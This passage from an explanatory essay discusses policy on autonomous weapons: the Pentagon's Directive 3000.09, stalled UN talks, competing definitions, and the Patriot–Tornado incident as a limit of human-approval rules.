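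Governments may restrict their use of autonomous weapons where the risk of escalation is greatest. According to an analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center, American leaders would probably limit these weapons during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to tasks such as gathering intelligence or laying smart mines. The mines are a large exception, though, because they attack without human approval.

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. The main document, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review many new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not say what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each shot. Like the Joint Chiefs' orders to MacArthur, the phrase can be read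 in different ways, which was probably part of its appeal.

International rules are less developed. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade. In November 2025, Mishra and colleagues found no global agreement on military uses of AI, only several overlapping, non-binding frameworks. Simmons-Edler and colleagues suggest this is partly because governments fear losing a military advantage if they accept limits that their rivals do not.

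Negotiators would also have to agree on what they are regulating. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that critics find the American definition so broad that it could cover naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition covers only systems that expand their own abilities beyond what people expected, which leaves out almost everything in use. A rule that a person must approve every attack would be simpler, but it would not have saved the Tornado, because the Patriot crew did approve that shot. To cover that case, the rule would have to specify how much time and information the person needs.
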